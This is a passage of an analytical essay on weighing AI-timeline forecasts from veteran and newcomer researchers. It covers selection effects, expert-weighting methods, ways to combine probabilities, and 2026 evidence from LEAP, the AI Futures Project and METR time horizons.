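A general method can also overtake specialists in several areas at once. Language researchers used to build separate systems for parsing sentences, recognising names, translating and answering questions, and a person could spend a career on one of these. Language models now do all of them. Someone who had worked on parsing for twenty years knew in detail what was wrong with parsers, but that gave her no reason to expect that a network trained to predict the next word would fix it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of experienced firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding was unexpectedly damaged. They have never had a chance to learn how such a fire behaves.

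Klein thinks that good experts often notice when a case is unlike any they have met, and some AI veterans seem to have done so. Others drew a more general lesson from long experience. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that over seventy years, methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. He had watched this happen in several areas, which a newcomer in 2019 could not have done.

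Newcomers have a blind spot too. A researcher who joined the field in 2020 has spent her whole career with methods that improve as training runs grow, so she may find it hard to imagine that the improvement could stop. Her older colleagues had similar trouble foreseeing how much these methods would improve.

### Research programmes and their leaders

A scientist who has built a laboratory around one approach has reasons to keep believing in it. The physicist Max Planck thought that new truths win when their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea on the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019).

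They started with 12,935 eminent scientists, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. To find the subfields these "stars" had worked in, they took each paper from a star's last five years on which the star was last author, the usual position for the head of the laboratory. An algorithm then found papers on similar topics by comparing titles, abstracts and keywords, and each star's paper and its matches formed one narrow subfield. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had twelve such papers and so contributed twelve of the 3,076 subfields.

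For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues found 31,142 subfields of living stars, matched by journal and year, number of authors, citations and the star's age. They then compared how the flow of papers changed after each death with how it changed in the matched subfields over the same period. In simplified form, the effect is

effect = (papers after ÷ papers before, where the star died) / (papers after ÷ papers before, where the star lived) − 1

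Suppose output falls from 10 papers a year to 8 in the matched subfields, and from 10 to 8.7 in the subfields where the star has died. That counts as an increase of about 9 percent relative to the matched subfields, even though output fell in both groups.

After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose 8.6 percent. The rise grew over time and offset the collaborators' decline after five years. Non-collaborators' papers in the top 1 percent by citations rose about 38 percent, while those in the bottom quarter did not increase. Most of the additional authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and they drew on newer ideas from outside it.

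The stars do not seem to have deliberately excluded outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on funding panels of the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The increase was 13 percent when the star had been highly cited and 4 percent otherwise.

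None of this measures what anyone believed. The stars may have been open to new ideas that outsiders never brought to them. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little support for the claim that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do. The new authors were outsiders but not necessarily young, and most of their papers did not overturn earlier work. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively early, which doesn't suggest that the oldest scientists are the greatest obstacle.

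The results may not apply to AI either. Azoulay and colleagues warn that insiders are more likely to take over where research needs expensive equipment, and they leave open whether industrial research works the same way. Frontier AI research is largely industrial and extremely expensive. If something similar does happen in AI subfields, a veteran in a subfield with a dominant leader would see few attempts to use outside methods, and might judge the subfield's prospects by the methods she has seen.

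### Who joins, who stays

Researchers' views can differ from other people's, and veterans' from newcomers', even if no one has learned anything from experience. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 graduates expect fast progress in AI and 500 do not. If 20 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second join the field, it gains 100 people who expect fast progress and 50 who do not. Two thirds of the entrants therefore expect fast progress before they start work. They may be right, but a survey of them is no better evidence for their view than a survey of all the graduates, who were evenly split.

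People who leave the field can reverse this or exaggerate it. The odds of finding someone who expects fast progress among those who remain are

odds among veterans = odds among graduates × (joining rate of fast ÷ joining rate of slow) × (staying rate of fast ÷ staying rate of slow)

where "fast" and "slow" stand for what people expect. If disappointed optimists tend to leave, perhaps 30 of the 100 will still be there after twenty years, along with 30 of the 50 others. Half of the veterans then expect fast progress, compared with two thirds of new entrants, and experience seems to have made people cautious although nobody has changed their mind. A funding collapse might do the opposite, driving out the doubters and leaving the true believers. If 40 of the 100 stay but only 10 of the 50, then 80 percent of the veterans expect fast progress.

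There seem to be no good figures on how the expectations of people who leave AI differ from those of people who stay. The reasons for joining have also changed between generations. AI offered little money or prestige in 1990, just after a collapse, but by 2023 it was one of the best-paid fields in the world.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compares public predictions by different groups and finds that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. People outside AI expected it later still. AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias from optimists being more likely to enter the field, since the gaps could have other causes. Its *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* suggests that AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, or may be close enough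 to the work to see something others cannot.

In 2015, according to AI Impacts, the gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least sixty between the least optimistic. We would expect this if people who think AGI is a century away rarely choose to work on it, but better information could also have persuaded the sceptics who did.

### Money and reputation

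Heads of AI companies have the most obvious reason to predict rapid advance, since it helps them raise money. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that they expect AGI in two to five years. It says they are easy to dismiss as biased, but points out that they know more than anyone else about the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if too optimistic.

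Employees who own shares in these companies have a similar interest, as do veterans who founded or advise them. But someone who already expects rapid progress has more reason to take a job that pays partly in shares, so owning shares does not prove that the money shaped the forecast. To find out whether it did, a researcher would need to know what people expected before they received their shares and whether they changed their minds afterwards.

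Scepticism can also serve a researcher's interests. An academic working on an alternative to language models will find it easier to get a grant if funders believe that language models are about to stall. Yann LeCun has founded a company to develop one and would benefit if investors shared his doubts. But the company cannot be the source of those doubts, because he was already expressing them years earlier while working for Meta, which was building language models itself.

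Forecasting carries different reputational risks for younger and older researchers. A thirty-year-old who forecasts human-level AI by 2030 gets attention now but may have to explain her forecast for the rest of her career. A seventy-year-old who forecasts it for 2150 won't live to see whether he was right. Veterans also have more past statements to defend, which makes it harder for them to change their minds in public, but they can more easily afford to give up a job. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company.

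Anonymous surveys remove most of the bias that comes from respondents protecting their reputations. They reduce financial bias less, because a respondent with most of her savings in her employer's shares may sincerely believe what she would like to be true.

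## How to weigh forecasts from researchers of different generations

Nobody has shown that veterans forecast AI better or worse than newcomers, so it would be a mistake to pick one group and ignore the other. A reader who has a forecast from each can combine them in five steps:

1. Check that both forecasts are about the same event and were made at about the same time.
2. Work out how much information the forecasters share, and count people who share most of it as fewer people.
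3. If they have scored forecasts, give more weight to those who did better.
4. Combine the forecasts.
5. Compare the result with measurements, or with other evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Averaging forecasts can give a meaningless result if they are for different events. In 2023, respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI put high-level machine intelligence at 2047 and full automation of labor at 2116. If a newcomer had given the first date and a veteran the second, their average of about 2081 would not be a forecast of either event.

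### How many opinions a group is worth

Researchers who trained at the same time read the same papers and saw the same demonstrations, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that everyone's forecast has the same typical error, and that the errors of any two people in a group of n have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The group's average is then only as accurate as the average of m people whose errors are unrelated, where

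m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eight veterans and 69 people with under ten years in their field answered the 2016 fraction question, and the first worked example uses those group sizes. Nobody has measured the correlation within each group, so 0.5 is an assumption. The eight veterans then count as 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent people, and the 69 newcomers count as 69/35, or about 2.0. At this correlation, no group can count as more than two. If the correlation were only 0.1, the groups would count as 4.7 and 8.8, and group size would matter more.

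Sixty-nine answers give a much better idea of what newcomers in general believe than eight answers give of what veterans believe, but the larger sample doesn't make the newcomers much more likely to be right.

Under the same assumption, adding a ninth veteran would raise that group's worth only from 1.78 to 1.80 independent forecasters. Consulting the other generation could help far more. If veterans' errors were uncorrelated with newcomers' errors, the average of the two groups would be worth about 3.7 independent forecasters. If the correlation between the groups were also 0.5, the average would be worth 1.9. The best reason to ask both generations is therefore that their errors may have different causes.

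### Weighting experts by test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of giving experts different weights. According to *Expert Elicitation*, the experts answer the analyst's main questions and also calibration questions from their own field, whose true answers the analyst can check. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below.

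The analyst then gives each expert two scores, which Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the calibration score and the information score. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, about 5 percent of the true answers should fall below her lowest value, 45 percent in each of the two middle ranges, and 5 percent above her highest value. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would stray at least this far from those shares through bad luck. The information score is higher when her ranges are narrower. In the usual version,

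weight = calibration score × information score

and anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight at all.

The method penalizes overconfidence heavily. Suppose that two experts each answer 20 questions. One true answer falls below the first expert's range, nine fall in each of the two middle parts, and one falls above, so her calibration score is 1. Five true answers fall in each of the second expert's four parts, so half of them are outside a range that should contain 90 percent, and her calibration score is about 0.0001. Even if the second expert's narrower ranges give her three times the first expert's information score, the first expert has more than 2,000 times her weight.

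Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in all but one, but the test favored them because it used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results. When Colson and Cooke set the weights using some questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26 studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, while equal weights were better calibrated on the new questions.

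Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) looked at prediction errors, using a plain average of the experts' best guesses as the baseline. Averaging the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights, and taking the median of the result, improved predictions by 29 percent. Using performance weights as well raised the improvement to 58 percent. Half of the gain therefore came from asking people for ranges and combining them properly, which requires no test questions. (Cooke is an author of both comparisons, so independent ones would be welcome.)

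Weighting forecasts by reputation instead of test scores would tend to favor veterans, who have had longer to build a reputation. Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, reports that weighting experts by citations did about as well as weighting them equally. In a few studies where experts rated one another, higher-rated experts tended to perform worse. This evidence is thin and second-hand, but it doesn't support counting a famous researcher's forecast several times over.

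To apply Cooke's method to AI, an organiser could ask veterans and newcomers for ranges on about twenty quantities that will be known within a year. The list should include robots and sales as well as benchmark scores, so that it doesn't favour one generation's speciality. The results would show who is badly overconfident about the next year. They would reveal less about 2050, because accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to long-term estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Until someone runs such a test, the best choice is to give each group equal weight. If each of the 77 people in the first example counted equally instead, the veterans would have only a tenth of the weight.

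### Combining two probabilities

The second worked example assumes that veterans give human-level AI by 2035 a 10 percent chance and newcomers give it 40 percent. With equal weights, the average is 25 percent.

The other common method averages odds. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and a 40 percent chance is odds of 2 to 3, or 0.667. Their geometric mean is

√(0.111 × 0.667) = 0.272

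and odds of 0.272 correspond to a probability of about 21 percent.

A difference of four percentage points between the methods hardly matters when the two groups are thirty points apart, but the choice of method matters more when one forecast is extreme. If the veterans had said 0.1 percent, the average would be 20 percent but the odds method would give 2.5 percent. If they had said 1 percent, the odds method would give about 8 percent, so it matters whether they have good grounds for choosing 0.1 percent over 1 percent. If they simply mean "very unlikely", averaging is safer.

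Combining forecasts as odds has the advantage that the result is the same whether new evidence is applied before or after combining. Suppose a new result is twice as likely if human-level AI will arrive by 2035 than if it will not. In the original example, the odds method gives 35 percent whether the groups update first or the analyst combines first. Averaging gives 38 percent if the groups update first and 40 percent if the analyst combines first.

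### What a small fraction should change

A veteran who reports that her subfield has covered less than 10 percent of the distance hasn't made a forecast, so there is nothing to average. Her report is evidence, and its value depends on how much more likely she would be to give it if progress were going to be slow:

new odds of slow progress = old odds × (chance of the report in a slow world ÷ chance of the report in a fast world)

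The third worked example assumes that the chance of a low fraction is 0.8 in a slow world and 0.5 in a fast one. The second figure is high because low fractions are common even shortly before rapid progress, if most of the progress comes late. A low fraction therefore multiplies the odds of slow progress by 1.6, which raises a starting estimate of 50 percent to about 62 percent and one of 20 percent to about 29 percent.

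Eight such reports would multiply the odds by 43 if they were independent, taking an even-handed reader to 98 percent. If the eight veterans are worth only 1.8 independent people, the multiplier is about 2.3 and the reader ends up near 70 percent. (Using the number of independent people this way is only a rough correction.)

Robin Hanson's extrapolation requires a much stronger assumption. A low fraction is near-proof of a long wait only if veterans would hardly ever report one when rapid progress was coming. If the chance of that were 0.05 instead of 0.5, a single report would raise the probability of a long wait from 50 to 94 percent. But Henry Kautz gave 10 percent for language in 2016, and rapid progress followed.

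### Current forecasts

The most quoted panel forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens.

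Removing the condition makes the forecast later. The experts' conditional forecast is a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8, the median probability that the condition holds, gives 20, 40 and 60 percent, so the chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057. This date is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly a system that an AI company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one of them. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The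 commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher has slightly less than an even chance of arriving in 2027.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than 5 times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
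| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus, late 2025 | Household robots that do various chores | Mid-2032 |

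Different definitions can't explain the gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat the best experts before 2028, while LEAP's experts give about a 20 percent chance that it will beat the 90th-percentile professional by 2039, even though that is easier. LEAP's definition also requires a commercial product and a majority of panellists who accept that it qualifies. These conditions could add some delay, but they would have to add more than a decade to reconcile the forecasts.

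The wording of LEAP's questions has caused trouble before. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* pointed out that the Institute had asked what share of panellists would choose each of three scenarios in 2030, then presented the answers as probabilities. Someone who predicts that 30 percent of panellists will choose a scenario hasn't said how likely the scenario is. The Institute corrected its report. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but the answer depends partly on how strict panellists will be when they vote.

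The critic also supplied the Metaculus date in the table, but considers the public forecasting platform's AI forecasts aggressive. A forecast of household robots in 2032 is compatible with white-collar work being automated in 2028, but not with HLMI or FAOL in 2028, since both include physical tasks.

None of these forecasts represents a generation, since even LEAP's published medians don't separate experts by experience. The forecasts were also made at different times. LEAP's panellists answered six months before METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a study of Anthropic. That study led several forecasters to shorten their timelines. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, he and his co-authors all expected one in 2027.

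The AI Futures Project's several methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but they rely heavily on METR's study and Anthropic's own figures. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people raising the alarm as a small world in which two of the leading voices are married to each other. A dozen alarming forecasts made in the two weeks after one study may therefore add little more evidence than a single forecast.

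### What METR's time horizons measure

METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to each model's results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. It doesn't measure how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

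METR (2026) found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and other analysts put the doubling time at around four months. Forecasts have tended to be too slow. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and called her forecasts much too conservative. But the 95 percent interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could hardly settle whether her forecasts were too conservative.

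LEAP's forecasts for the 80 percent horizon held up just as poorly. The median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts didn't expect the horizon to reach eight hours until 2030. If it doubled every four months, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in less than six months.

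Researchers who have reanalysed METR's data trust the trend more than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early doublings may have required little improvement in AI ability.

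Another limit is that the tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed were also new to the tasks, and an employee who knows the code would often be much quicker. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the older set of tasks. It released a harder set on 20 November, together with an analysis by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving at an exponential rate on some tasks but did worse where success took judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of those tests useful.

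Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody can say which time horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any would. Kokotajlo had earlier cut the time horizon he required from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A veteran researcher might reasonably have judged that model differently.

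### Epoch's index and the speed-up at Anthropic

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks, so it depends less on a single kind of task than METR's horizon does. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin calls it the one number he would choose to follow, but he notes that other ways of analysing the data show less acceleration since September 2024.

Analysts often convert the index into time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the conversion rule as about five points for each doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At Epoch's 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. This agrees with METR's trend, but the rule comes from the models METR tested, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

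The benchmarks in the index mostly have answers that a program can check, so companies can train models on problems like these more easily than on running a shop. METR used Anthropic's version of the index for its November study.

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their finding that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true acceleration in well-defined tasks could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. Lifland and colleagues estimated an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times from these figures. In August, even using their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of that speed-up by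 November at less than 4 percent.

There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow in the period it used for comparison. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with other companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training compute is only one input, so METR and the economists may both be right.

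The study still counts against one sceptical explanation. In July, Wiblin thought a jump in Anthropic's index was probably a one-time effect of training a much larger model, because the next model had returned to the old trend. He added that a further speed-up would be a big deal. METR's data include several newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, and the faster growth has continued.

### How the measurements compare with real work

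The strongest evidence against the rapid forecasts comes from AI companies' own data. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their research, Naam calculated that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths derived from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, now overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

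Lifland and colleagues, meanwhile, calculate that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the same scenario. One comparison covers how fast a company's test scores improve, and the other covers which jobs its researchers can hand over to AI without checking the work. The scenario assumed that the two would advance together.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay things by only 20 months if performance on real tasks doubled every four months. Naam thinks it is growing much more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that allow a rough check:

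| Length of task for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's kind of curve to each month's two figures gives a 50 percent horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80 percent horizon, however, rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. (Two points per month are a very thin basis for a curve, and the 80 percent values lie well outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved.)

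So Naam and the people he criticises may both be describing the same systems correctly. The agents have become much better at occasionally finishing a long task, but hardly better at reliably finishing a short one. In METR's tests, the length of task that agents could finish occasionally and the length they could finish reliably had grown at similar rates. If the first has grown faster than the second in real research, then when a superhuman AI researcher arrives depends on how much reliability the job requires, which nobody knows yet.

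### Where veterans' testimony matters

Veteran researchers have something to contribute on reliability. Their experience of driverless cars and AI winters is relevant to two assumptions behind a forecast of rapid advance: that the last steps won't take long, and that progress won't stall first.

Veteran researchers' testimony can change a forecast of rapid advance without overturning it. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher by 2028 a 60 percent chance if progress doesn't stall and a 5 percent chance if it does, and puts the chance of a stall at 20 percent. Her overall forecast is 49 percent. If conversations with veterans persuade her that a stall has a 40 percent chance, her forecast falls to 38 percent. These numbers are assumptions, but she would have to change her view of stalls by a very large amount to come anywhere near Hanson's forecast of centuries.

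Long experience adds little to a researcher's knowledge of growth since 2024, because the measurements are public. The fractions that veterans gave Hanson describe periods that ended before this growth began.

No one has spent a career watching AI do AI research, but veterans can still say how earlier improvements in their own productivity affected the field. Wiblin repeats a researcher's remark that some jobs that took him a year of his PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks partly to shared code. Those jobs became several hundred times faster, yet Wiblin thinks this only kept progress roughly constant. Automating research would go much further than sharing code, but the anecdote is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic, whose staff feel 12 times as productive, is moving 12 times as fast. METR itself regards those self-reports as very weak evidence.

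### Whether this boom is different

Veterans can reply that people had a reason to think every boom was different. The early theorem provers and the expert systems of the 1980s also convinced people, and funding collapsed at the end of both booms.

This is weak evidence as a base rate. A simple rule for small samples adds one stall and one success to the record before taking the share of stalls. By that rule, two stalls in two booms give a 75 percent chance that the next boom will stall. The deep-learning boom that began in 2012 has lasted fourteen years without a comparable collapse, and if it counts as a success, the chance drops to 60 percent. Neither figure predicts when a stall would come, and a stall that began in 2035 would not rule out a superhuman AI researcher in 2028.

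A better test is to compare the reasons for optimism in each boom. Revenue is not a new reason, since XCON also paid for itself, although AI companies now take in more than $50 billion a year. The booms differ more clearly in their predictions. Simon and Newell looked at two years of progress and expected far too much of the next ten. In this boom, people have extended measured trends and made dated forecasts, and benchmark results have mostly arrived earlier than predicted. An outside view that considers the direction of these errors, and not only the AI winters, is less favourable to the veterans.

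The veterans' case is much stronger for work that is hard to score. Wiblin describes a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm that the company Andon Labs has put AI models in charge of. Both places function, but the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and its AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. Most new cafés fail under human managers too. Still, no measurement shows that models are improving at such work as quickly as at programming.

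In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is a qualitative change or the result of larger budgets, and suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle the question. If it is mainly the result of larger budgets, this boom could fade like earlier ones once spending stops growing.

A veteran researcher who expects progress to stall can make that forecast testable by specifying what would count as a stall. For example, she might predict that the 80 percent time horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks will still be under an hour at the end of 2027. If she is right, the AI Futures Project is very unlikely to be right about a superhuman AI researcher that year. OpenAI has begun to publish figures that could be used to test the two forecasts against each other.
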